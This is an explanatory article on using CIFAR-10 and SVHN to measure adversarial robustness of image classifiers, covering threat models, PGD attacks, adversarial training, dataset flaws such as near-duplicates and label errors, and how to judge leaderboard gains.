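# CIFAR-10 and SVHN as adversarial robustness benchmarks: how to judge a reported gain when everyone reuses the same test images

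## What the two datasets are and how robustness is measured on them

CIFAR-10 and SVHN are public collections of small labelled images that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers, contains single digits cropped from pictures of house-number signs. Both also serve as benchmarks of adversarial robustness, which is how well a classifier handles images that someone has slightly altered to make it fail. To test a new defence, researchers typically train a model with it, attack the model on the dataset's test images and report its robust accuracy, the percentage of those images it still classifies correctly.

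The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly for years. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for shaping the layers of an image network, and a model modified to follow them scored 71.07%, up from the previous best of 70.69%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) then reported 73.71%. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the rise from 71.07% to 73.71% means that 264 more images were classified correctly under attack.

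The redesigned layers cannot explain the gain of 264 images, because Bartoldson and colleagues had gone back to a standard network design. Their model trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic data (images made by a generative model), using more than 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations. They chose its size and the amount of data using formulas fitted to many earlier runs. With the same amount of computation as the 70.69% model, a smaller network reached 71.59%, which suggests that about two points of the gain required the additional computation. Other explanations remain possible. Choices made along the way may have adapted to these particular 10,000 images, the attack may have missed weaknesses that a better one would find, and some of the 264 images may have been classified correctly by luck. Later sections examine these possibilities, which all depend on what the images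 are and what the percentage measures.

### The images

Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, built CIFAR-10 out of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Colleagues at MIT and New York University had spent six months assembling that collection. They searched the web for every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a lexical database, and kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each. They threw out exact duplicates and pictures that were mostly white, and shrank the rest to 32 by 32 pixels. (Tiny Images itself is no longer in circulation; the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry puts its retraction down to sensitive content.)

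The search terms were very unreliable labels, so Krizhevsky's group paid students to weed out the mistakes. Each student took one class and went through everything that the search engines had returned for the class name and for narrower terms, such as "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate" for "ship". Students were to keep a picture only if the class name was a likely answer to the question of what it shows, it was not a line drawing, and it contained only one prominent object of the class. That object could be partly hidden or seen from an odd angle. The students were paid by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. The researchers then checked every label themselves and removed near-duplicates by comparing pixel values, with a threshold loose enough to catch re-saved copies of the same file. Some faults remained, as the next section describes.

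CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each of ten classes. Krizhevsky randomly assigned 5,000 images from each class to the training set and the other 1,000 to the test set. Because both sets come from the same pool, a test score measures how well a model does on more pictures of the same kind.

Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) introduced SVHN in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They wanted to read house numbers automatically to improve online maps. They ran a detector over street-level photographs from urban areas in various countries, with its threshold set low so that it would pick up odd-looking signs as well as easy ones. As a result, 99% of the patches that reached human labellers showed no house number. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, screened the patches and transcribed the digits. Most classification work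 uses a version in which each digit, originally 9 to 403 pixels tall, is resized to fit a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Netzer and colleagues reported human accuracy of 98.0% on the test digits, against 90.6% for their best system.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Content | photographs, ten classes | house-number digits, 0 to 9 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 73,257 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 26,032 |
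| Additional training images | none | 531,131 |
| Labelled by | paid students, checked by the researchers | Mechanical Turk workers |
| Weight of one test image | 0.01 percentage points | about 0.004 percentage points |

The 531,131 additional SVHN digits are easier than the rest of the dataset. To collect so many, Netzer and colleagues raised the detector's threshold, which made its detections about five times as precise but lost around half of the signs it would otherwise have caught, and those were the difficult ones. Training on the additional digits as well gives a model roughly eight times as many examples. Papers differ on whether they do this, and two SVHN results are comparable only if both papers made the same choice. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022), for instance, reports SVHN experiments that leave the additional digits out.

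### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model give a wrong output. Measuring robustness requires a limit on how much the attacker may change the input, because without one the attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A threat model sets this limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, no experiment could refute the claim that a defence works.

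In the usual CIFAR-10 threat model, the attacker succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. The attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its weights. This follows an old principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so 3,072 values in all. Each value is a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum), and the attacker may raise or lower every one by at most 8. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since the scale stops at 0. Most software divides the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes the limit 8/255, or about 0.031.

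Mathematicians call the largest single change in a list of numbers its ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm, and papers accordingly write the set of allowed changes δ as

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad \varepsilon = 8/255.$$

ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. It limits how far each value can move but not how many values can move, so an attacker normally changes nearly all of them. Even if changes are restricted to whole numbers, each value has up to 17 options. That allows up to 17^3,072 combinations, a number with more than 3,700 digits, so nobody can try them all.

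The rule leaves out many attacks, such as rotating the picture, shifting its colours further, or sticking something on the object before the camera sees it. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited". They argue for using it anyway because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, and because the rule is precise enough for two laboratories to measure the same thing. A high score under the rule is therefore necessary for security but far from sufficient.

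### Robust accuracy and the search for a worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model f classifies correctly. Robust accuracy asks for more. For n test images x<sub>i</sub> with correct labels y<sub>i</sub>, it is

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \mathcal{S}\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. One successful change out of all those possibilities turns an image from a 1 into a 0.

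Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which roughly means that no efficient general method is likely to exist. Researchers instead attack each image and count the ones for which the attack finds no adversarial example. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so the count is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

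The 73.71% model classified 9,368 of the 10,000 clean images correctly. AutoAttack, the fixed sequence of four attacks that is now the standard test, found adversarial examples for 1,997 of those, leaving 7,371, or 73.71% of the full set. A better attack could lower that number but not raise it.

Most attacks on images are versions of projected gradient descent, or PGD. They rely on the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label, and on the gradient, which says for each of the 3,072 values whether a small increase would raise the loss or lower it. One step of PGD is

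$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y))\big).$$

Here x<sup>t</sup> is the image after t steps, L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, suppose the red value of one pixel is originally 120, the budget is 8, and the step size is 2. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, say 125. The gradients below are invented for the example.

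| Step | Value before | Gradient | After moving by 2 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | +0.003 | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | 127 | +0.010 | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | 128 | −0.400 | 126 | 126 |

The second step overshoots, and the projection brings the value back to 128, the most the budget allows. In the third step the gradient has changed sign, because the other 3,071 values have also moved and the best direction for this one is now down. The size of the gradient doesn't matter, since +0.003 and −0.400 both produce a move of exactly 2. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker checks whether the model's answer is wrong.

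Measured robustness depends on how many steps the attack takes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, whose experiments made PGD the standard attack, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. The model was the same each time, so the drop of more than ten points came from the stronger attack.

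Mądry and colleagues thought that no attack using gradients alone would lower the figure much further. They had restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images, and although the runs ended in different places, their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. This is decent evidence for the models they examined, but it does not carry over to a defence that makes the gradients uninformative.

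### Adversarial training

The same paper gave the field its main defence. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, written θ, to make the loss small on the training images. Mądry and colleagues asked for weights that make the loss small after an attacker has done the worst that the budget permits:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

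In the formula, the inner maximum is an attack on a single image x with label y, 𝔼 averages over images, and the outer minimum is training. In practice, adversarial training means running several PGD steps on each image in a batch of training images, computing the loss on the attacked versions, adjusting the weights to reduce it, and repeating with the next batch.

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient taken at the worst-case image is a sound direction for improving the weights, but the theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on experimental evidence that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. They also found that the method needs large networks. Small ones trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image. The robust model's accuracy on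 clean images was about eight points below the 95.2% that a network of its type can reach with ordinary training.

### Where the benchmark and its budget came from

*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of the early literature, already lists CIFAR-10 as one of the three datasets most used to evaluate attacks, along with ImageNet, a much larger set of web photographs, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It also describes MNIST and CIFAR-10 as easy to attack and defend because they are small and simple, but CIFAR-10 has since proved hard to defend. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey written from the defender's perspective, includes SVHN in its corresponding list of datasets.

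The budget of 8 became the convention through Mądry and colleagues. They trained their CIFAR-10 models with 7 PGD steps of size 2 and a total budget of 8, published the code, and invited everyone to attack the result. In their main text, they give no reason for choosing 8 over 6 or 10, saying only that the allowed changes should capture what looks similar to people. On MNIST they allowed 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 levels out of 255, so they clearly did not regard one number as natural for all images.

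Later papers mostly inherited the 8/255 budget. Croce and colleagues set it for the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, their public ranking of robust models, and explained that they rely on thresholds from the literature under which the true label should stay the same. *SORA* (2026), on a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, lowers the budget to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, where larger changes might alter the true label. It keeps 8/255 for its other datasets, citing its use in all previous work. Precedent is now the main justification for 8/255. There is nothing wrong with a shared convention, but this one assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what people see in an image, and researchers can test that assumption.

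### Why researchers keep using the same images

Researchers use these small images largely because adversarial training takes so much compute. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, one iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary training iteration, and the method also needs large networks. Images of 32 by 32 pixels keep the computation within reach of a university group. Peng and colleagues, who did their design work on ImageNet, had to use a faster and cruder form of adversarial training there because the standard kind was too slow.

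Researchers also choose CIFAR-10 because a new defence's score means little without the scores of older defences, and those exist for CIFAR-10. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* gives three reasons for choosing CIFAR-10, SVHN and two other datasets, one of which is that competing papers use them. RobustBench made comparison on CIFAR-10 easier. Croce and colleagues released it with more than 120 evaluations and a library of over 80 trained models, which anyone can download to build on or to test a new attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls it the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness. RobustBench's original leaderboards covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a sister dataset with a hundred classes) and ImageNet, but not SVHN, which helps to explain why SVHN is so often used as a second dataset.

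There is also still room for improvement. Even the 73.71% model, which classifies almost 94% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, gets about a fifth of those wrong under attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat the 8/255 rule as the standard example of a simple, well-defined threat and say that even such "toy" problems remain largely unsolved, though much of the field has moved on to language models.

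Direct counts of robustness papers that use each dataset are hard to find, so the available figures are proxies. Croce and colleagues cite a tally of more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples by the time they wrote, without a breakdown by dataset. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) reports that CIFAR-10 was the second most common dataset, after MNIST, at the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In a neighbouring field, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) reviews attacks that copy a model by querying it and counts 38 papers that used CIFAR-10 and 15 that used SVHN. If robustness research is at all similar, CIFAR-10 has been used a good deal more than SVHN.

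### What a held-out test set guarantees

Wear matters because of the reason for having a test set in the first place. What anyone wants to know is how often a model errs on images in general, or at least on all images of the kind that the dataset samples. Recht and colleagues write this as the population loss, and the test set gives an estimate of it:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(x)\ne y] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\ne y_i].$$

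Here 𝒟 is the source of the images. With enough test images, the two sides will be close, and we can use statistics to calculate how close. The argument's one condition is that f must not depend on the test images. The argument also applies to robust accuracy if we replace "wrong on the image" with "wrong on at least one allowed change to the image".

A coin-tossing example shows what goes wrong when the condition fails. Suppose that 1,024 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Someone picked beforehand can expect five correct answers, and that score fairly measures their lack of knowledge. But the chance that at least one of the 1,024 gets all ten right is about 63%. If we pick that person afterwards because of their score, the score no longer measures their knowledge. On ten new questions, they could expect about five correct answers.

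Machine learning researchers do this in a milder form, and Recht and colleagues describe two ways it happens. Within a project, researchers try many settings and keep the ones that do well on the test set. Across projects, they build on published methods that became known because they did well on the same test set. Either way, results on the test images shape the next model, which is then scored on those same images. This is test-set reuse, and any score inflation it causes is adaptive overfitting. The size of that inflation has to be measured, because many of the improvements researchers select are real rather than due to chance.

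Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, chose the model size and data size for the 73.71% model using formulas fitted to losses on attacked CIFAR-10 test images, so those images helped determine the configuration that was later scored on them. The effect is probably small, because the formulas have only a handful of adjustable constants and can't fit much that is peculiar to particular images. Dependence across papers is harder to avoid. Even a researcher who uses the test set only once, at the end of a project, starts from a network design, a loss function and a training schedule that others kept because they had scored well on the same 10,000 images.

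## Check the images and labels

Some of CIFAR-10's test images have close copies in its training set, so test images can influence a model even if nobody looks at a test score. Other test images have wrong labels, and SVHN's test digits differ from its training digits. None of these faults is large, but many reported gains are also small, so it is worth estimating how much each fault could change a score.

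### Near-duplicates

Krizhevsky's comparison of pixel values missed many near-duplicates, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel or raising its contrast changes nearly every value. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched by content instead. They trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 training images and used one of its last layers to turn every image into a list of numbers, so that similar-looking images got similar lists. For each test image, they found the training image with the most similar list. One person then went through the pairs, closest first, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row showed different things.

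The search found 286 test images with a copy in the training set and 39 with a copy elsewhere in the test set, together 3.25% of the test images. None of the copies was exact. Most pairs came from the same camera shot and differed in colour, position or scale. ResNet-110, a common network design, correctly classified every test image that had a training copy, although its error rate on the full test set was 5.3%.

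Barz and Denzler replaced all these images with new ones from Tiny Images and called the result ciFAIR-10. They trained six network designs and tested each on both test sets. Error rates were 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points higher on ciFAIR-10, averaging about 0.41. Only two designs swapped places in the ranking, and they had been 0.01 points apart on the original test set.

The number of copies depends on how strictly you define a copy. Recht and colleagues inspected the ten nearest training images under each of two similarity measures and counted any pair that showed the same object in the same pose. They found about 800 such test images (8%) and estimated that these could change clean accuracy by at most one point. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) also reports many near-duplicates left in ciFAIR-10, possibly because Barz and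 Denzler considered only the single nearest neighbour. It is safer to treat 3.25% as a low estimate.

Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for robust accuracy, where the copies could matter more. A model with 95% clean accuracy has little room to improve on easy images, but accuracy under attack is much lower and could rise further. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy against ten-step PGD was about 93% on training images and 44% on test images. If copies behaved exactly like training images, the model's accuracy under this attack would be about fifty points higher on them than on ordinary test images.

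A short calculation gives the worst case. Let R be the measured robust accuracy, d the share of test images with training copies, and D the robust accuracy on those images. The robust accuracy on the remaining images is then

$$R_{\text{rest}} = \frac{R - dD}{1-d}.$$

Suppose a model resists every attack on the copies, so D is 100%. The table applies this assumption to the two record scores from the previous section.

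| Measured robust accuracy | Without the 286 copies | Without 800 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 71.07% | 70.22% | 68.55% |
| 73.71% | 72.94% | 71.42% |
| Difference: 2.64 points | 2.72 points | 2.87 points |

Copies could therefore inflate either score by roughly 0.8 to 2.5 points, but the difference between the models would remain and even grow slightly. Copies could produce a gain only if the newer model benefited from them more than the older one did. In the extreme case, the older model does no better on the 286 copies than on other images, and the newer one gets them all right. That would account for 83 of the 264 additional images.

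The real effect is probably well below these limits. Most copies differ from their originals by far more than 8 levels at many pixels, so a model can resist every allowed change to the training image but not every allowed change to its copy. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) also gives some indirect evidence from CIFAR-100. It examined unusual training images that a model has to memorise, along with the test images whose classification depends on them. During adversarial training, clean accuracy on those test images climbed towards 40%, but memorisation hardly helped their robust accuracy. But those pairs are not necessarily near-duplicates, so the result cannot settle the question for CIFAR-10.

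Checking whether duplicates account for a gain doesn't require a new attack if the model's results for each image are available. Barz and Denzler published their list of duplicates, so it is enough to count how many of the additional correct images are on it. If a gain of 264 images were spread evenly over the test set, about 8 would be among the 286 duplicates. Finding 60 there would be a reason to doubt the gain. Testing on ciFAIR-10 also takes little compute, since only the 325 replacement images need attacking.

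The training set also contains duplicates of its own images. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) removed 5,275 images that an automatic tool flagged as duplicates, more than a tenth of the set. Barz and Denzler did not look for these, because at worst they give some images extra weight in training. But they matter to anyone who sets aside random training images to choose between models. Many of those images will have a copy among the ones still used for training, so scores on them will be somewhat too high.

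### Wrong and doubtful labels

If a photograph of a cat is wrongly labelled "dog", a model that recognises the cat under every allowed change scores 0 for robust accuracy on that image. To score 1, it must answer "dog" under all of those changes.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten datasets with a method called confident learning. They trained a network on the training images, then fine-tuned it on parts of the test set so that the prediction for each test image came from a network that had not seen its label. For each class, they set a threshold equal to the average probability the network gave that class on images with that label. Suppose the average for images labelled "cat" is 0.80. An image labelled "dog" then counts as a probable cat if the network gives it a cat probability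 of 0.85. The method uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong and flags that number of images, starting with those where another class's probability exceeds the given label's by the most.

The method flagged 275 CIFAR-10 test images. Northcutt and colleagues showed each one to five Mechanical Turk workers, who could choose the given label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. That left 54 errors, or 0.54% of the test set. A majority chose the suggested label for 18 of them and neither label for 4. There was no majority for the other 32.

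The true number may be higher, because nobody checked the 9,725 images that the method did not flag. On ImageNet, where experts did check a sample of unflagged images, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate from about 6% to nearly 20%. A similar jump on CIFAR-10 is unlikely, because ImageNet has a thousand classes, many hard to tell apart. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower count of 38 wrong labels, found by pooling the votes of four vision-language models (which take images and text), two label-checking tools and the original labels.

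The 54 mislabeled images make up 0.54 points of accuracy, which is more than the 0.38-point gap between 70.69% and 71.07% and about a fifth of the 2.64-point gap between 71.07% and 73.71%. These comparisons overstate the risk, because both models are scored against the same 54 wrong labels. Label errors can produce a gain only if the newer model matches those wrong labels more often than the older one does.

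This happens on a small scale. Northcutt and colleagues tested 13 ordinary CIFAR-10 models on the 18 images with a clear correction. VGG-19 matched the wrong label on 9 of them and the corrected label on 7. VGG-11, a smaller network, matched the wrong label on 5 and the corrected label on 12. Correcting the labels would therefore shift the comparison by 9 images, or 0.09 points, in favour of VGG-11. VGG-11 would overtake VGG-19 only if the share of mislabelled images in the test set were about five percentage points higher. These tests did not involve attacks, but 54 label errors are also too few to explain a gain of a point or more in robust accuracy. They account for at most 2% of the 2,629 images that the 73.71% model gets wrong under attack.

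Doubtful images are more common. Pang and colleagues report 1,325 CIFAR-10 test images with a plausible second label. In datasets with few classes, they attribute most such cases to uncertainty about what the image shows rather than to a second object. Their threshold for adding a label was low. Under their weighting, any two of the four vision-language models could add one, and they estimated that each model alone was right only 65% to 82% of the time. Still, an image that already looks a little like another class should be easier to attack. A list of doubtful images could help explain where robust models fail, but it is not a reason to discard those failures.

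There is no sound estimate of how many SVHN test labels are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues did not include SVHN, and the other evidence consists of individual examples. Yang and colleagues found a training image that appears twice, labelled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other, and another image that is clearly mislabelled. Netzer and colleagues reported a human accuracy of 98.0%, which gives a rough idea of the scale. People disagreed with the labels on about 2% of digits, which would be about 520 test images, but an unknown share of those disagreements are the people's own mistakes.

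### SVHN's test digits are different

A random split, like Krizhevsky's, makes the training and test sets alike apart from chance. SVHN's official split does not have this property. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, showed this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure that researchers normally use to judge generated images. A network trained on ImageNet turns each image into a list of features. For each of two sets of images, one then calculates the average features μ and their covariances Σ (how the features vary together), and compares them:

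$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

A low value means the network represents the two sets similarly. Xiao and colleagues drew two separate sets of 10,000 images from the training data and one from the test data, and repeated this five times. If the split between training and test data were random, the second training set and the test set should be equally far from the first training set.

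| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN after a random re-split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set to training set | 5.20 | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| Training set to test set | 5.21 | 16.69 | 3.33 |

CIFAR-10 passes, but SVHN fails by a wide margin. SVHN's test digits also seem easier than its training digits. Xiao and colleagues trained generative models, which learn how probable each image is, and some of the models gave the test digits higher probabilities than the digits they had trained on. They think this is probably because the test set covers only part of the training set's variety and has a larger share of easy images.

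Ordinary classifiers had similar losses on the official split and on a random one, which may be why nobody had noticed the mismatch in more than ten years. Xiao and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy. An easier test set could raise every model's score and make the drop from training to test digits look smaller than it should, but it would not obviously favour one defence over another. The mismatch is a serious problem when someone judges a generative model by the probability it assigns to the test digits, as a robustness researcher might when choosing a model to produce synthetic SVHN images.

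Xiao and colleagues published their random re-split as SVHN-Remix and proposed it for tasks other than classification. It is no use for re-testing existing models trained on the official split, because about 74% of its test digits come from the official training set.

### How far apart the classes are

If a cat and a dog in the dataset were almost identical, an attacker could turn both into the same image, and no classifier could get both right. Yang and colleagues checked whether the datasets contain such pairs. For each image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest change in any single value, as in the attack budget. They left out three faulty SVHN training images, including the digit with two labels. They also repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels. The table gives the smallest distances they found, converted to levels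 out of 255.

| Smallest distance between differently labelled images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Two training images | 54 | 24 |
| A test image and a training image | 56 | 28 |
| Two training images, random labels | 32 | 3 |
| A test image and a training image, random labels | 25 | 26 |

An attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, so two images can be made identical only if they are at most 16 levels apart. With the true labels, all distances between images of different classes are larger than that. An attacked CIFAR-10 test image is within 8 levels of the original and at least 48 from every training image of another class. More generally, Yang and colleagues prove that if all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, the rule "choose the class that contains the nearest image" withstands every change of size up to r.

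This rule requires the images of each class in advance, including the test images. Yang and colleagues also trained networks with the test images included, to show that a network can represent such a solution. These networks reached 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 99.90% on SVHN. The same training method without the test images gave about 42% and 51%.

The measurement therefore rules out one explanation for a low score, that the datasets contain images no classifier could separate within the budget. It does not show that anyone can learn from 50,000 examples how to separate them. Even when the labels are random, CIFAR-10 images with different labels are at least 25 levels apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for labels that nobody could predict on new images. With 3,072 values per image, almost any two photographs differ a good deal in at least one value.

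Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not guarantee perfect robustness on the wider population of images, where closer pairs may exist. They partly attribute the weakness of current methods to poor generalisation from training to test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and emphasises the amount of training data. Distances between unaltered images also do not show whether people can still recognise an image after an attack, which affects the highest score worth aiming for.

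### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020, after Prabhu and Birhane audited its categories in *Large image datasets* (2020). The search terms used to collect the images included racist and misogynistic slurs, which became labels for pictures of people. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), all of these slurs remained uncensored in the dataset until it was withdrawn. Prabhu and Birhane had called for the offensive categories to be removed, but the creators withdrew the whole dataset. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes their explanation that there were too many images to inspect and that the images were often too small for people to recognise.

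The reason for withdrawing Tiny Images hardly applies to CIFAR-10, a far smaller set of animals and vehicles that Krizhevsky's group checked by hand, and researchers have kept using it. The withdrawal does affect how researchers can check CIFAR-10, because the replacement images in ciFAIR-10 and the new test set that Recht and colleagues built both came from Tiny Images. Recht and colleagues could match the original closely because every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in Tiny Images, filed under the search term that produced it. Anyone who wants another similar test set must now either use withdrawn data or collect pictures elsewhere and accept some distribution shift.

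The withdrawal of Tiny Images also makes some older results harder to audit, since several defences trained on extra images taken from it. The collection contains many near-copies of CIFAR-10's test images. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) removed 24,000 of them before training on the rest of the collection. Without the full collection, a reader can still compare a published set of extra images with the test set, but cannot repeat the selection that produced it.

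## Separate the method from the training data

Much of the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came with more training images and larger networks. In April 2026, the best score on RobustBench was 73.71%. The best score for a model trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images was 58.09%, compared with 57.14% in 2020. Over that period, the record without added images rose by less than one percentage point, while the overall record rose by almost eight. Researchers may also have put less effort into training without added images. When a new defence is introduced with more data or a larger network, readers cannot tell from its score which of them helped.

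### The leading scores

Nearly all the leading models are WideResNets, a standard type of image network. The numbers in a model's name give its depth and width, so WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

The table below starts with Mądry and colleagues and with TRADES, a form of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues (2019) that penalises a model when an attack changes its output. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) added 500,000 real photographs to the training data. Gowal and colleagues (2020) and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) combined extra real images with a much larger network. Gowal's group tried synthetic images in 2021, and Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) took the record with better synthetic images. The last row is MeanSparse (2024), which adds a filter to an already trained network.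 The scores are from RobustBench in April 2026, all at a budget of 8/255 except TRADES, whose budget is very slightly smaller.

| Work | Extra (real) images | Synthetic images | Network (parameters) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | none | none | WideResNet-34-10 (46 million) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | none | none | WideResNet-34-10 (46 million) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
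| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 | none | WideResNet-28-10 (36 million) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | yes, number not listed | none | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | yes, number not listed | none | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | none | 100 million | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
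| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | none | 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | none | 50 million | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | none | 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 (366 million) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | none | 300 million | the same network with the filter | 93.60% | 75.28%, later 73.10% |

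Papers from 2026 disagree about which model leads. *VanillaBench*, from July, puts MeanSparse first with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%. A stronger attack has since lowered that score to 73.10%, which is below the score of the same network without the filter. RobustBench's maintainers want the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy, whichever attack produced it, so their table puts Bartoldson and colleagues first and MeanSparse second. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes the 70.69% model as the state of the art, although its own results include a model at 71.07%.

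In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reported a higher robust accuracy of 76.4% after replacing the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' model. Wang used a different set of attacks, under which the original model scored 74.1% instead of 73.71%, so the relevant gain is 2.3 points. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for a simple kind of data that a robust classifier can need many more examples than an ordinary one. Each example x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1:

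$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g.$$

Here θ is a fixed list that the learner has to discover, g is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets its strength.

Suppose that d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The noise in any single number is usually larger than the signal, but a learner can still succeed after one labelled example. It uses the numbers in that example as weights, computes the weighted sum of the numbers in a new example, and answers according to the sign of the sum. The signal contributes 10,000 to the sum and the noise typically shifts it by about 2,600, so the answer is almost always right.

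An attacker who can move every number by up to 0.25 does the most damage by moving each one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the sum by 0.25 times the total of the weights' absolute values. With only one training example, the weights are mostly noise and their absolute values average about 4.1. The attack then removes about 10,200, which is the whole signal, and the classifier is wrong about half the time. If the learner averages four examples instead, the noise in the weights halves, the attack removes only about 5,400, and the classifier is almost always right again.

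For this kind of data, one example is enough without an attacker, but the number a learner needs under attack grows in proportion to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any method is wrong about half the time under attack.

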